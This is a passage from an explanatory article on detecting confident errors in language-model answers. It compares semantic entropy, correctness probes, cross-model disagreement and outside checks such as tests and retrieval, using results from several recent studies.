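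With a budget of 15%, the developer would choose a threshold of 0.50, and the system would answer three-quarters of the questions. With a budget of 10%, the threshold would be 0, and the system would answer half. No threshold meets a budget of 5%, so the system would have to decline every question.

The selective risk on new questions can differ from these figures. Eight errors in 100 answers are compatible with a true error rate of about 4% to 15%, and the threshold is reliable only if users ask questions similar to the ones the developer marked.

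### The floor on risk

Suppose that n₀ questions tie at zero entropy and the model gets e₀ of them wrong. Entropy can't be negative, so any threshold that lets the system answer at all releases all n₀ answers. A higher threshold adds n₁ more questions, of which e₁ are wrong, and the selective risk becomes

(e₀ + e₁) / (n₀ + n₁)

This value always lies between e₀/n₀ and e₁/n₁. If the model is wrong more often at higher entropy, as is usual, the lowest selective risk the monitor can reach while still answering is e₀/n₀. (The floor can be slightly lower if answers just above zero happen to be more accurate, for example because the clustering program split some right answers that meant the same thing.)

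*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) suggests breaking ties by adding a little random noise to the scores. This lets the developer choose any coverage, but a random half of the tied answers has the same expected error rate as the whole group. *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (2025) warns that sorting tied answers by correctness during evaluation makes the selective risk look lower than it is.

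In the earlier 1,000-question example, 880 answers had low entropy and 120 of them were wrong. If all 880 have an entropy of exactly zero, the lowest error rate the monitor can reach by setting a threshold is 120/880, or 13.6%, down from 20%. To reach it, the monitor must withhold the other 120 answers, of which 80 are wrong and 40 are right. If the allowed error rate were 15%, it could release about 23 of the withheld answers.

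Drawing more samples can lower the floor by breaking some of the ties, though at the cost of coverage, as an earlier table showed.

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, compared semantic entropy with their own method, which answers only when five fine-tuned versions of a model sufficiently agree. With Gemma 2 9B on CoQA, their method answered 47.6% of the questions. They couldn't match that coverage with a threshold on semantic entropy, because most questions were tied at zero entropy and even the strictest threshold answered too many. When they replaced the passages with wrong ones, the entropy monitor still answered most of the questions, while their own method answered 3.6%.

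A score without ties can also have a floor if errors are common among the answers it ranks as safest. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen 7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. With average token probability as the score, the model could answer only 0.9% of the questions at an error rate of 10%. When the model checked its own answers instead, it could answer 46.3% at the same error rate. The floor therefore depends on the score as well as the model.

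### A test with three question sets

Phillips and colleagues looked for this floor in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B. They used 1,000 questions from each of TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions without the answer options), with the same sampling settings as the 2024 *Nature* study. They used 70% of the questions for training, 15% to set the threshold and 15% for testing.

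On TriviaQA, many of Qwen's right and wrong answers had zero entropy. The paper charts these answers but doesn't count them. A correctness probe, which uses the model's activations just before it starts to answer, gave them a range of scores and often rated the wrong ones as riskier. The probe's AUROC for Qwen was 0.888, compared with 0.844 for semantic entropy, and combining the two gave 0.910. For Llama and Ministral, semantic entropy did better than the probe on the same questions.

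The clearest floor on the error rate was Ministral's on BioASQ, where it got about half of the questions right. The researchers tried three scores related to entropy: token probability, semantic entropy, and a classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether semantic entropy will be high. None brought the error rate down to 15% unless the model answered almost none of the questions. When the researchers set the threshold to meet a strict target for the error rate, the actual rate was well above that target.

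Adding the correctness probe lowered Ministral's error floor, even though AUROC fell from 0.811 for semantic entropy alone to 0.791 for the combination. This can happen because AUROC measures the whole ranking, while meeting a strict error target depends only on the answers ranked safest. The evidence for the floor's exact value is weak because few answers determine it. At 20% coverage, only 30 of the 150 test questions are answered, and one more error would raise the selective risk by more than three percentage points.

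The probe most helped the scores that take less compute. On TriviaQA, the average AUROC of token probability rose from 0.65 to 0.81 with the probe, but the probe alone reached 0.80. The next table shows how much the probe added to semantic entropy. The target gap is the average distance between the error rate the developer asked for and the one the system produced, over targets from 5% to 30%. The combination's averages are calculated from the four models' results.

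| Question set | Model accuracy | AUROC, entropy alone | AUROC, with probe | Target gap, entropy alone | Target gap, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 52–72% | 0.83 | 0.84 | 8 points | 5 points |
| BioASQ | 36–50% | 0.76 | 0.74 | 11 points | 16 points |
| MedicalQA | 17–23% | 0.70 | 0.69 | 41 points | 49 points |

Phillips and colleagues describe the gains as broad and name semantic entropy on MedicalQA as the clearest exception. They suggest the probe is hard to calibrate when a model is rarely right. But combining the probe with semantic entropy improved on semantic entropy's AUROC in only 5 of the 12 pairings of model and question set, and the average target gap also got worse on BioASQ.

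Some of the large gaps are probably due to how the metric scores systems that decline to answer. If a system answers no questions at a given target, the metric uses the model's overall error rate in place of the selective risk. Gemma got 83% of the MedicalQA questions wrong and the average target was 17.5%, so a system that never answered would have a gap of about 65 points. Six of the seven methods tested on Gemma, including the combination of entropy and probe, have the same gap, 65.7 points. These systems probably declined every question, which is reasonable when a model is wrong 83% of the time.

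The floor also varied between models. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy brought Llama's error rate below 15% at useful coverage without the probe. These models are all small and the questions all have short answers, so the floors may be higher or lower in current commercial systems.

### Passing uncertain questions to a stronger model

A system can pass a question it is uncertain about to a larger model instead of declining to answer. Pishehvar and colleagues tested whether a small model's semantic entropy is a good basis for this decision. They used Gemma 3 1B and 12B on 250 problems from GSM8K, with ten samples per problem. The small model alone got 37.2% right and the large one 48.4%.

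The table shows four thresholds. The error rates among the problems that the small model kept are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Problems the small model kept | Wrong among those | Right overall | Right overall if passed on at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 46% | 50.0% | 41.3% |
| 44% | 32% | 52.8% | 43.5% |
| 23% | 7% | 51.6% | 46.0% |
| 11% | 4% | 49.6% | 47.3% |

At the best threshold, the combined system's accuracy was 9.3 percentage points higher than that of a system that sent the same number of problems to the large model at random. It was also more accurate than the large model alone, because the small model solved some problems that the large one got wrong.

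At the strictest threshold, the small model kept 27 answers, and only one was wrong. Low entropy was therefore a good sign of a right answer here, although one error in 27 is compatible with a true error rate of up to 19%. Wrong calculations can lead to many different numbers, which may be why few of this model's errors were confident. At the threshold that was best for passing problems on, about a third of the small model's kept answers were wrong, so that threshold would be a poor choice for a system that has to guarantee its answers.

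Much of the paper is about controls that can expose a misleading result, such as the comparison with question difficulty described earlier. On GSM8K that comparison was demanding because the difficulty score counted the calculation steps in the reference solution, and a real system wouldn't have that solution.

In another control, semantic entropy predicted whether the small model was wrong (AUROC 0.871) better than it predicted whether the large model would fix the error (0.734). Both models failed on 43% of the problems, and disagreement among the small model's answers is only indirect evidence of what the large model can do.

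Pishehvar and colleagues also calculated that always choosing the right model would gain 8.8 percentage points over always using the large one on GSM8K, but only 2.1 on the artificial arithmetic, so even an excellent signal would have had little effect there. In a small preliminary test on PopQA, both models lacked most of the facts. Passing those questions to the large model would have been pointless, and the researchers concluded that the system needed a way to look up facts instead.

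The last control compares the cost of this approach with that of always using the large model. If one answer from the large model costs as much as 12 from the small one, drawing ten samples for every problem and passing 56% of the problems to the large model costs 10 + 0.56 × 12 = 16.7 units per problem, compared with 12 for always using the large model. In a separate run, five samples gave nearly the same AUROC as ten and reduced the cost to 11.6, while three gave a noticeably lower AUROC. The researchers estimated the cost ratio from the models' sizes, and real prices could differ.

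The positive result comes from one pair of models and one set of problems, though it held up on a second sample of 150 problems, with an AUROC of 0.863.

### Questions with several right answers

High entropy can be a false alarm when a question has more than one right answer. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2026) contrasts two questions about diabetes. The question of which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack has one answer, insulin, but the question of which drug is suitable for type 2 has several. A model that knows all of these drugs may name a different one in each sample.

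To test this, the researchers added reference probabilities to two existing sets of questions with several answers, MAQA and AmbigQA. They estimated the probabilities by counting how often English Wikipedia mentions each answer together with the subject of the question. For one essential component of the fire triangle, the counts gave fuel 0.36, heat 0.35 and oxygen 0.29. They then measured a model's error as the distance between the reference probabilities p* and the model's own probabilities p:

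KL(p*‖p) = Σ p* log(p*/p)

The table gives the range of scores for six models or model versions with 8 to 14 billion parameters. A score is the chance that a method correctly ranks two questions by error, so guessing would again score 0.5.

| Method | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Small neural network trained on activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
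| Disagreement among three different models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

All three methods did much worse when questions had several answers. Tomov and colleagues also prove that no score calculated only from the model's answer probabilities can solve this problem, because the same probabilities can match the reference exactly for one question and be far from it for another.

This result doesn't directly measure how well a monitor would catch false answers. Suppose one model outputs the three parts of the fire triangle in the reference proportions. Its entropy is 1.1 and its distance from the reference is 0. Another outputs "fuel" 98% of the time and each of the other parts 1% of the time, so its entropy is 0.11 and its distance is 1.86. The second model has the larger error by the researchers' measure, but every answer from both models is right. A monitor meant to stop falsehoods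 would withhold the first model's answers because their entropy is high. A developer could reduce such false alarms by asking for a complete list of the right answers, though the program would then have to compare lists.

### Does consistency tell us anything about truth?

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) raise a more general objection in *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML. They argue that most methods for measuring a language model's uncertainty are a form of unsupervised clustering, which sorts data into groups without labels. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning without comparing them with the facts, so it measures consistency, not correctness. In their conference slides, a model wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia three times, and a user trusts it because it seems confident.

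They extend the argument to P(True), in which the model judges its own answer, because the model's activations form separate groups for high and low scores. This is less convincing, because almost any score that depends on the activations could produce such groups. In their own data, the two methods also differ a lot. They listed the tenth of a set of science questions that each method rated most uncertain, and only 8% of the questions on either list were on both. Their argument excludes methods that train a classifier on marked answers or compare several separately trained models.

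Chen and colleagues argue that high AUROCs don't make consistency a good enough substitute for correctness, because easy cases dominate these averages and the link between consistency and correctness breaks down for confident errors, where it matters most. The evidence supports the claim about confident errors. Semantic entropy did no better than guessing on the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues collected, and Ministral had a floor on BioASQ despite an AUROC of 0.81.

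A score can still be informative about correctness without measuring it directly. Tomov and colleagues prove this for questions with one right answer, using the model's average loss. The loss on a question is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. Suppose the average loss is 0.3, and on 80% of questions the model gives some answer a probability of at least 0.95. If that answer is wrong, the right one has a probability of at most 0.05, so the loss on that question is at least about 3.0. Confident errors can therefore make up at most about 0.3/3.0 = 10% of all questions, or 12.5% of the confident answers. So a model that predicts well on average can't be wrong on many of its confident answers. The bound is much weaker for a model with a high loss, and it doesn't limit the share of errors that are confident.

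Experiments also show that agreement among a model's sampled answers contains information that its other signals lack. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model on 1,500 SimpleQA questions. The share of 16 samples that gave the same answer separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.825. The model's stated confidence reached only 0.559, and a score like P(True) reached 0.596, because both were close to certainty for nearly all answers. The researchers excluded refusals, so the result applies only to questions the model tried to answer.

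Chen and colleagues are therefore right about what these methods measure, but wrong that they fail as a practical safeguard in general. In the 1,000-question example, entropy catches 80 of the 200 errors. Chen and colleagues consider a filter inadequate, especially in high-stakes applications, even if it removes most of the obvious failures. Whether that is fair depends on what the filter is for.

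The proposed test also doesn't show whether a monitor catches confident errors. It measures how many errors a monitor catches when it may raise a false alarm on fewer than 0.1% of right answers. A monitor with such a strict limit flags only the answers with the highest uncertainty. Semantic entropy could do well on this test by catching errors that differ in every sample, and still miss every confident error. Selective risk at a fixed coverage would be a better test, because it counts the confident errors among the answers that the monitor releases.

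### Where entropy alone is enough

Entropy helps a reviewer decide which answers to check first. In the 1,000-question example, a reviewer who checks the 120 answers with higher entropy finds 80 errors, while one who checks 120 answers at random finds about 24. The other 880 answers still contain about 120 errors.

An uncertainty monitor can also help decide when to run a search or call a stronger model, as on GSM8K. If the monitor misses a confident error, the user is no worse off than without the monitor. But the search or stronger model has to be able to fix the errors, and the benefits have to justify the computation that sampling requires.

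For a system that answers users without further checks, entropy is enough only if the floor is below the error budget. The developer has to measure the floor on marked questions like the ones users will ask, and again after changing the model or prompt. Questions that often have several right answers need a different score or format.

The right budget depends on how much harm a mistake does. The low-entropy answers in the example include about 6.3 right ones for every wrong one. If a wrong answer does less than 6.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good, releasing them all is better than declining every question. If a wrong drug dose does 50 times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should withhold even its unanimous answers unless another signal can separate right from wrong.

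## Which other signals can reveal a confident error?

Another signal can help with confident errors only if it separates right answers from wrong ones when all of a model's samples agree. Many studies report a single AUROC for all questions, and a method can score well on that measure by catching errors on which the samples disagree. Far fewer studies test repeated errors separately. Their results so far suggest that a model's activations contain more information than its probabilities about whether a repeated answer is right, and that a second model can add to that information.

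### Training a correctness probe

To train a correctness probe, researchers record the model's activations at the last token of answers they have marked right or wrong. The simplest kind of probe, logistic regression, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the marks as well as possible. *The Confidence Manifold* uses this kind of probe. Tan and colleagues instead use a small neural network with layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. They train a separate network on each layer of the language model and keep the one that does best on held-out questions.

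A trained probe adds almost no computation, because the model has already produced the activations while answering. Most of the work is in marking answers right or wrong, but a rough probe needs few marked answers. *The Confidence Manifold* also tests a rule that averages the activations for right answers and for wrong answers, then classifies a new answer by which average is closer. For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, this rule had an AUROC of 0.69 with 25 marked answers and 0.76 with 100.

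The paper compares probes with other scores on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

| Model | P(True) | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

The gap is large, but it is weaker evidence about confident errors than it seems, because the models didn't write the answers. TruthfulQA supplies right and wrong answers to each question, and the probe reads the model's activations as the model processes them. A probe that can distinguish a myth from a fact in supplied text may still miss the myth when the model generates it as its own answer.

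The test is also unfair to semantic entropy, which is calculated from sampled answers and so normally depends only on the question. A right and a wrong answer to the same question would then have the same entropy, so the AUROC would stay close to 0.5 however well the method works in ordinary use. The advantage over P(True) disappeared on three other question sets, where P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 for Qwen2 7B and the rule based on averages scored 0.91 to 0.97.

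Tan and colleagues' test is better evidence because their models wrote the answers. In the results given earlier, probes averaged 0.81 on self-consistent errors and semantic entropy averaged 0.46.

The probe's main weakness is that it performs worse on kinds of questions it wasn't trained on. When *The Confidence Manifold* trained probes only on TruthfulQA and tested them on the three other sets, average AUROCs ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. Training on several question sets raised the range to 0.73–0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models. The drop between Tan and colleagues' two question sets was much smaller, perhaps because TriviaQA and SciQ both contain short factual questions. A probe also works only for the model it was trained on, so developers have to retrain it when they change models.

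### Raw scores before normalisation

A model first computes a raw score for each token, called a logit. To get probabilities, it raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. If there are only two candidate tokens, with logits of 10 and 5, the first has a probability of 0.993. Logits of 20 and 15 give the same result, because only the difference between them matters.

Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, argue that the discarded level of the logits is informative, since high logits may indicate that the model had plenty of relevant training. Their method samples several answers and groups them by meaning, as semantic entropy does. It then calculates an energy for each meaning cluster:

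E = −(1/n) Σ (average logit of the answer's tokens)

The sum runs over the answers in the cluster, and n is the total number of samples. Lower energy means more certainty. If all five samples fall in one cluster with an average logit of 20, the energy is −20. If only three of the five fall in the cluster, with the same average logit, the energy is −12. The score therefore depends on both agreement and the size of the logits, but when all samples agree, it depends only on the logits.

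Ma and colleagues report results for this case, using only questions on which all samples fell into one cluster. Semantic entropy is always zero on these questions, so its AUROC is 0.5.

| Model and questions | Wrong answers among these (calculated) | AUROC of Semantic Energy | Wrong answers released if 95% of right ones are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, Chinese SimpleQA | 44% | 0.667 | 80% |
| Qwen3 8B, TriviaQA | 25% | 0.621 | 87% |
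| ERNIE 21B, Chinese SimpleQA | 23% | 0.589 | 88% |
| ERNIE 21B, TriviaQA | 14% | 0.658 | 83% |

The paper's headline gain of more than 13% is the average difference between these AUROCs and 0.5, in percentage points. The improvement is real but small. A monitor that had to release 95% of the right answers would catch only 12–20% of the confident errors.

Semantic Energy needs no training and no more samples than semantic entropy, but it needs the logits, which most commercial providers don't supply. It also has a theoretical problem, which Ma and colleagues acknowledge. The training loss depends only on probabilities, so it doesn't give the overall level of the logits any meaning. Any link between that level and the model's knowledge is a side effect of how developers initialise and regularise the network. A threshold that works on one set of questions may therefore not work on another.

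### Samples as a multiple-choice question

A model may judge an answer better when it can see the alternatives. In *Clustered Self-Assessment*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026) take a model's greedy answer, sample eight more, and group the answers by meaning. They then give the same model a multiple-choice question with one option for each group, plus "None of the above". The confidence score is the probability the model assigns to the letter for the greedy answer. For a question about the stard10 protein, the options might be the growth pathway, cell migration, genetic exchange and "None of the above". If the model puts most of its probability on the last option, that is a sign that all its sampled answers are wrong.

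Across seven open models, the method had AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94 on TriviaQA and 0.82 to 0.85 on Natural Questions. Without the sampled alternatives, the scores fell to 0.74 to 0.89 on TriviaQA and 0.61 to 0.80 on Natural Questions.

This dependence on alternatives is a problem for confident errors, because when all samples agree, the question has only one real option besides "None of the above" and the method is nearly the same as P(True). In Tan and colleagues' test, P(True) averaged 0.66 on self-consistent errors, so the high overall AUROCs probably come mostly from questions where the samples differ. The Qwen3 and Gemma models in the study were also base models, which tend to be better calibrated than the tuned versions most people use.

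The method requires token probabilities but no answers marked right or wrong, and Cao and colleagues got competitive results with only two extra samples. They also trained a probe to predict the new confidence score from the model's activations. On unfamiliar questions, its predictions were closer to the actual results than those of a probe trained on marked answers. But when the model gives a false answer with high confidence, the score labels that answer as right, so a probe trained on these scores could learn to rate some confident errors as correct.

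### A second model reads the answer

Tan and colleagues used a second model because they found that self-consistent errors rarely carry over from one model to another. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. This is one pair of models, and the Llama model is five times as large, so it may be able to answer more of the questions correctly. The count also leaves out questions on which Llama gave the same wrong answer in most but not all of its samples.

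Their cross-model probe gives the first model's answer to the second model to read, and trains a separate probe on the second model's activations. The final risk score is a weighted average of the two:

risk = (1 − λ) × (first model's probe) + λ × (second model's probe)

The researchers chose λ, between 0 and 1, on held-out questions. On self-consistent errors, the second model raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 when the training and test questions came from the same set, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they came from different sets.

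Tests with different second models suggest that combining two models' activations helps when both models are small, but that a large second model helps mainly because a probe on its activations detects the errors better than a probe on the first model's. On SciQ, a probe on Qwen2.5 7B's own activations had an AUROC of 0.825 for that model's self-consistent errors. A probe on the smaller Llama 3.2 3B had 0.813 alone, and combining the two gave 0.845. Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.874 alone and 0.879 in combination. With Qwen2.5 72B, the best λ was 1, which ignores the first model's activations. A developer who can run a 70B model on every answer could also use it to answer the questions, although reading an answer takes less computation than writing one.

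Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use a second model without any marked answers. The second model reads the question and answer once, and the program records the probability it gives to each token of the answer. If the answer has T tokens and the second model gives token t the probability p_t, the cross-model perplexity is

exp(−(1/T) Σ log p_t)

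For a one-token answer, a probability of 0.8 gives a perplexity of 1.25, and a probability of 0.02 gives 50. In the paper's example, Llama 3 8B gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. Qwen2.5 7B assigns that year a low probability, so the perplexity is high and the monitor flags the answer.

On MMLU, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own token entropy. The difference was largest for OLMo 7B, whose own entropy had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing, while the perplexity from Qwen2.5 7B had one of 0.90. On TriviaQA with the supporting passages, the first model's own probabilities sometimes detected errors better. These tests included low-confidence errors as well as confident ones, so they don't show exactly how well the method detects confident errors.

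The next table compares the methods that researchers have tested separately on confident errors. The Semantic Energy figures come from questions on which the model's answers were unanimous, whether right or wrong. Tan and colleagues didn't limit their right answers to unanimous ones, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| Method | AUROC on confident errors | Marked answers for training | Extra computation per answer |
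|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | None | Ten samples |
| Semantic Energy | 0.59–0.67 | None | Several samples |
| P(True) | 0.66 | None | One short query |
| Correctness probe | 0.81 (0.75 on the other question set) | Needed | Almost none |
| Cross-model probe | 0.86 (0.83 on the other question set) | Needed | One reading by a second model |

### Comparing answers from several models

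Another approach lets each model write its own answers and measures how much they differ. This works even when developers have access only to text. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, calculate two quantities from a similarity score between answers, where 1 means the same meaning:

self-disagreement = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

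total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and the other models' answers

The difference between total uncertainty and self-disagreement is the disagreement that comes from the choice of model. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its self-disagreement is 0. If the other models' answers have an average similarity of 0.3 to that answer, total uncertainty is 0.7, all of it from disagreement with the other models.

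The researchers used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer, on ten tasks that included question answering, translation and summarisation. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest self-disagreement, the other models still disagreed significantly more with wrong answers than with right ones. The published chart compares the distributions for wrong and right answers, so it doesn't directly show how many confident errors a monitor could catch.

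Total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC than self-disagreement on every task. Both methods used ten answers, but total uncertainty took two from each of five models instead of ten from one. On SimpleQA, it raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The practical gains were smaller. When a system answered only the 80% of questions with the lowest uncertainty scores, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 69.2% on HotpotQA and from 69.0% to 70.2% on TriviaQA, but fell from 75.0% to 73.0% on TruthfulQA.

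Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the weak results on TruthfulQA to questions with several acceptable answers, which make models disagree even when they are right. Shared misconceptions are another likely cause, because a myth common in training text can mislead all five models. Kimia Hamidieh, the lead author, says in MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* that choosing models from different companies worked better than many more complex approaches.

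The evidence from computer code is stronger. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, group programs by their behavior rather than their text. Two programs belong to the same cluster if they produce the same outputs for a set of test inputs, so the clustering doesn't require knowing the correct outputs.

In one study, researchers sampled six programs from a single model for each easy problem in LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems. Among problems where at least three programs were wrong, five or more shared the same wrong behaviour on 31% of problems for GLM4 9B and 49% for Qwen3 8B. When three of the six programs came from each model, this share fell to 6%. Any five programs must then include at least two from each model, so the 6% is a rough measure of how often the two models share a mistake. On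 some of the other problems, the second model may have been right.

Wei and colleagues then tested how many correct programs a monitor could accept while accepting at most 5% of the incorrect ones. All versions used twelve samples.

| Main model | Right programs accepted, samples from one model | Samples from two models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 39.6% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 18.0% | 48.9% |
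| gpt-oss 20B | 40.5% | 60.4% |

For Qwen3 Coder and gpt-oss, the single-model figures almost exactly double when the limit on wrong programs rises from 5% to 10%. This suggests that more than 10% of the wrong programs were tied at the lowest entropy, and that the published figures assume a random choice among the tied programs. If so, no threshold on single-model entropy could have met either limit without rejecting every program. Adding a second model broke enough of the ties that the limit could be met.

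### Errors that models share

Comparing two models' answers can't reveal a mistake that both make, and such mistakes are common when models must choose from fixed options. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

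*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models that are both wrong agree more often when they come from the same developer, and also when they are more accurate. The second finding is a problem for monitoring because better models may share more of the mistakes they still make.

Models from different developers can also share confident errors. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 four-option science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and picked the same wrong option on 10 of them, compared with about 5 expected by chance. GPT-4.1 picked the same wrong option as Claude Haiku 4.5 on 10 of the 15 questions both missed, and as Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12, which could be chance. Both models in a pair usually gave their shared wrong answer consistently when asked repeatedly. All four models were wrong on six questions,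 though a few of those may have faulty answer keys.

These figures can't be compared directly with Tan and colleagues' 9.6% because they have different denominators. The 87% and the 10 of 14 are shares of the questions that both models got wrong, while the denominator of the 9.6% also includes questions that the second model got right. Fixed options also make shared errors more likely, since there are only a few wrong answers to choose from. Models can differ more on open questions, so a second model should be more useful there.

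The most detailed study of this problem is Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They had 15 open models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, judge whether claims were true. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

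Adding a more accurate second model can help more than adding one from a different family. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, only 4% of false claims would get past both. For one type of probe, the researchers found an average correlation of 0.36 within model families, which would raise that share to 9.8%. The average across families was 0.26, which would give 8.2%. If one of the models accepted only 10% of false claims, the share would fall to 6.3%, even at the higher correlation.

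Pairing models from different families lowered the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Reading activations instead of text lowered that share from 13.3% to 9.1% because the probes were more accurate, although their errors were at least as correlated as the errors made when reading text.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no labeled answers. It presents each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and the program can count these contradictions automatically. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this check exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted in their text answers. It can't expose a model that accepts the false claim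 and rejects the true one, as a consistently wrong model usually will.

The researchers then trained a detector to find false claims among those that both models accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on familiar questions but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new question sets. Activations from one model worked as well as activations from both, which fits evidence from Tan and colleagues that using a better model to read the answer matters more than adding a second model.

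### Checking against the world

All the signals so far come from models, and a falsehood that is common in training text can distort them all. An outside check doesn't depend on what any model learned. When GPT-4 claimed that 13 × 745 = 9677, a calculator would have given 9685. A short program that tries every divisor from 2 to 98 can prove that 9677 is prime, even if the model is confident that it isn't.

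Running code against tests works the same way. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a program must go backwards through a list and count the steps until it has collected every number from 1 to k. Qwen3 8B wrote three different programs that all counted only the numbers from 1 to k, so semantic entropy was zero. A test with the correct expected output of 4 steps for the list 3, 1, 5, 4, 2 with k = 2 would expose the error, because these programs would return 2.

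However, somebody has to know that output. Wei and colleagues point out that thorough tests rarely exist in advance for new problems, and that tests written by a model may be wrong. A model that misreads the task could write a test that expects 2. Tests also cover only the inputs they contain, so passing them all doesn't prove a program is right. But running tests usually takes little compute, and they work as well on unfamiliar problems as on familiar ones.

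A formal proof covers every possible input. A proof checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from fixed rules, so the check doesn't require answers labeled right or wrong or depend on the model's confidence. Finding the proof and stating the problem in formal language are the difficult parts. If the formal statement doesn't match what the user meant, a valid proof can still support the wrong answer.

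Formal methods can also be impractical for ordinary code. Wei and colleagues tried a tool that searches for any input on which two programs behave differently. Without hand-written limits on the inputs, it tried impossible ones, such as arrays of negative length. On complex programs, it often reached its 30-second time limit, and the method then had to treat the programs as equivalent. Comparing outputs on test inputs indicated much better whether the programs were correct.

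For most factual questions, the only outside check is to look up the answer. Retrieval, which means searching a trusted collection of documents, can correct an error that every model shares. If a model always answers that aluminium is the lightest structural metal, checking a reference book will show that it is magnesium. Retrieval needs no marked answers, and it is most useful on unfamiliar questions, since the documents can contain facts missing from the training data. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that reliability has to come from better models or from basing answers on sources, rather than from consensus.

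Retrieval requires a search for each question and a collection that somebody keeps accurate and up to date. It can also introduce errors. The false passages in Zhou and colleagues' experiment made models give wrong answers without becoming less certain, so a monitor has to check the source as well as whether the answer matches it.

Some questions have no outside check when the model answers. For example, no document, test or proof can settle in advance whether a particular patient will respond to a drug. For such questions, a developer has only the signals from models and the judgement of an expert.
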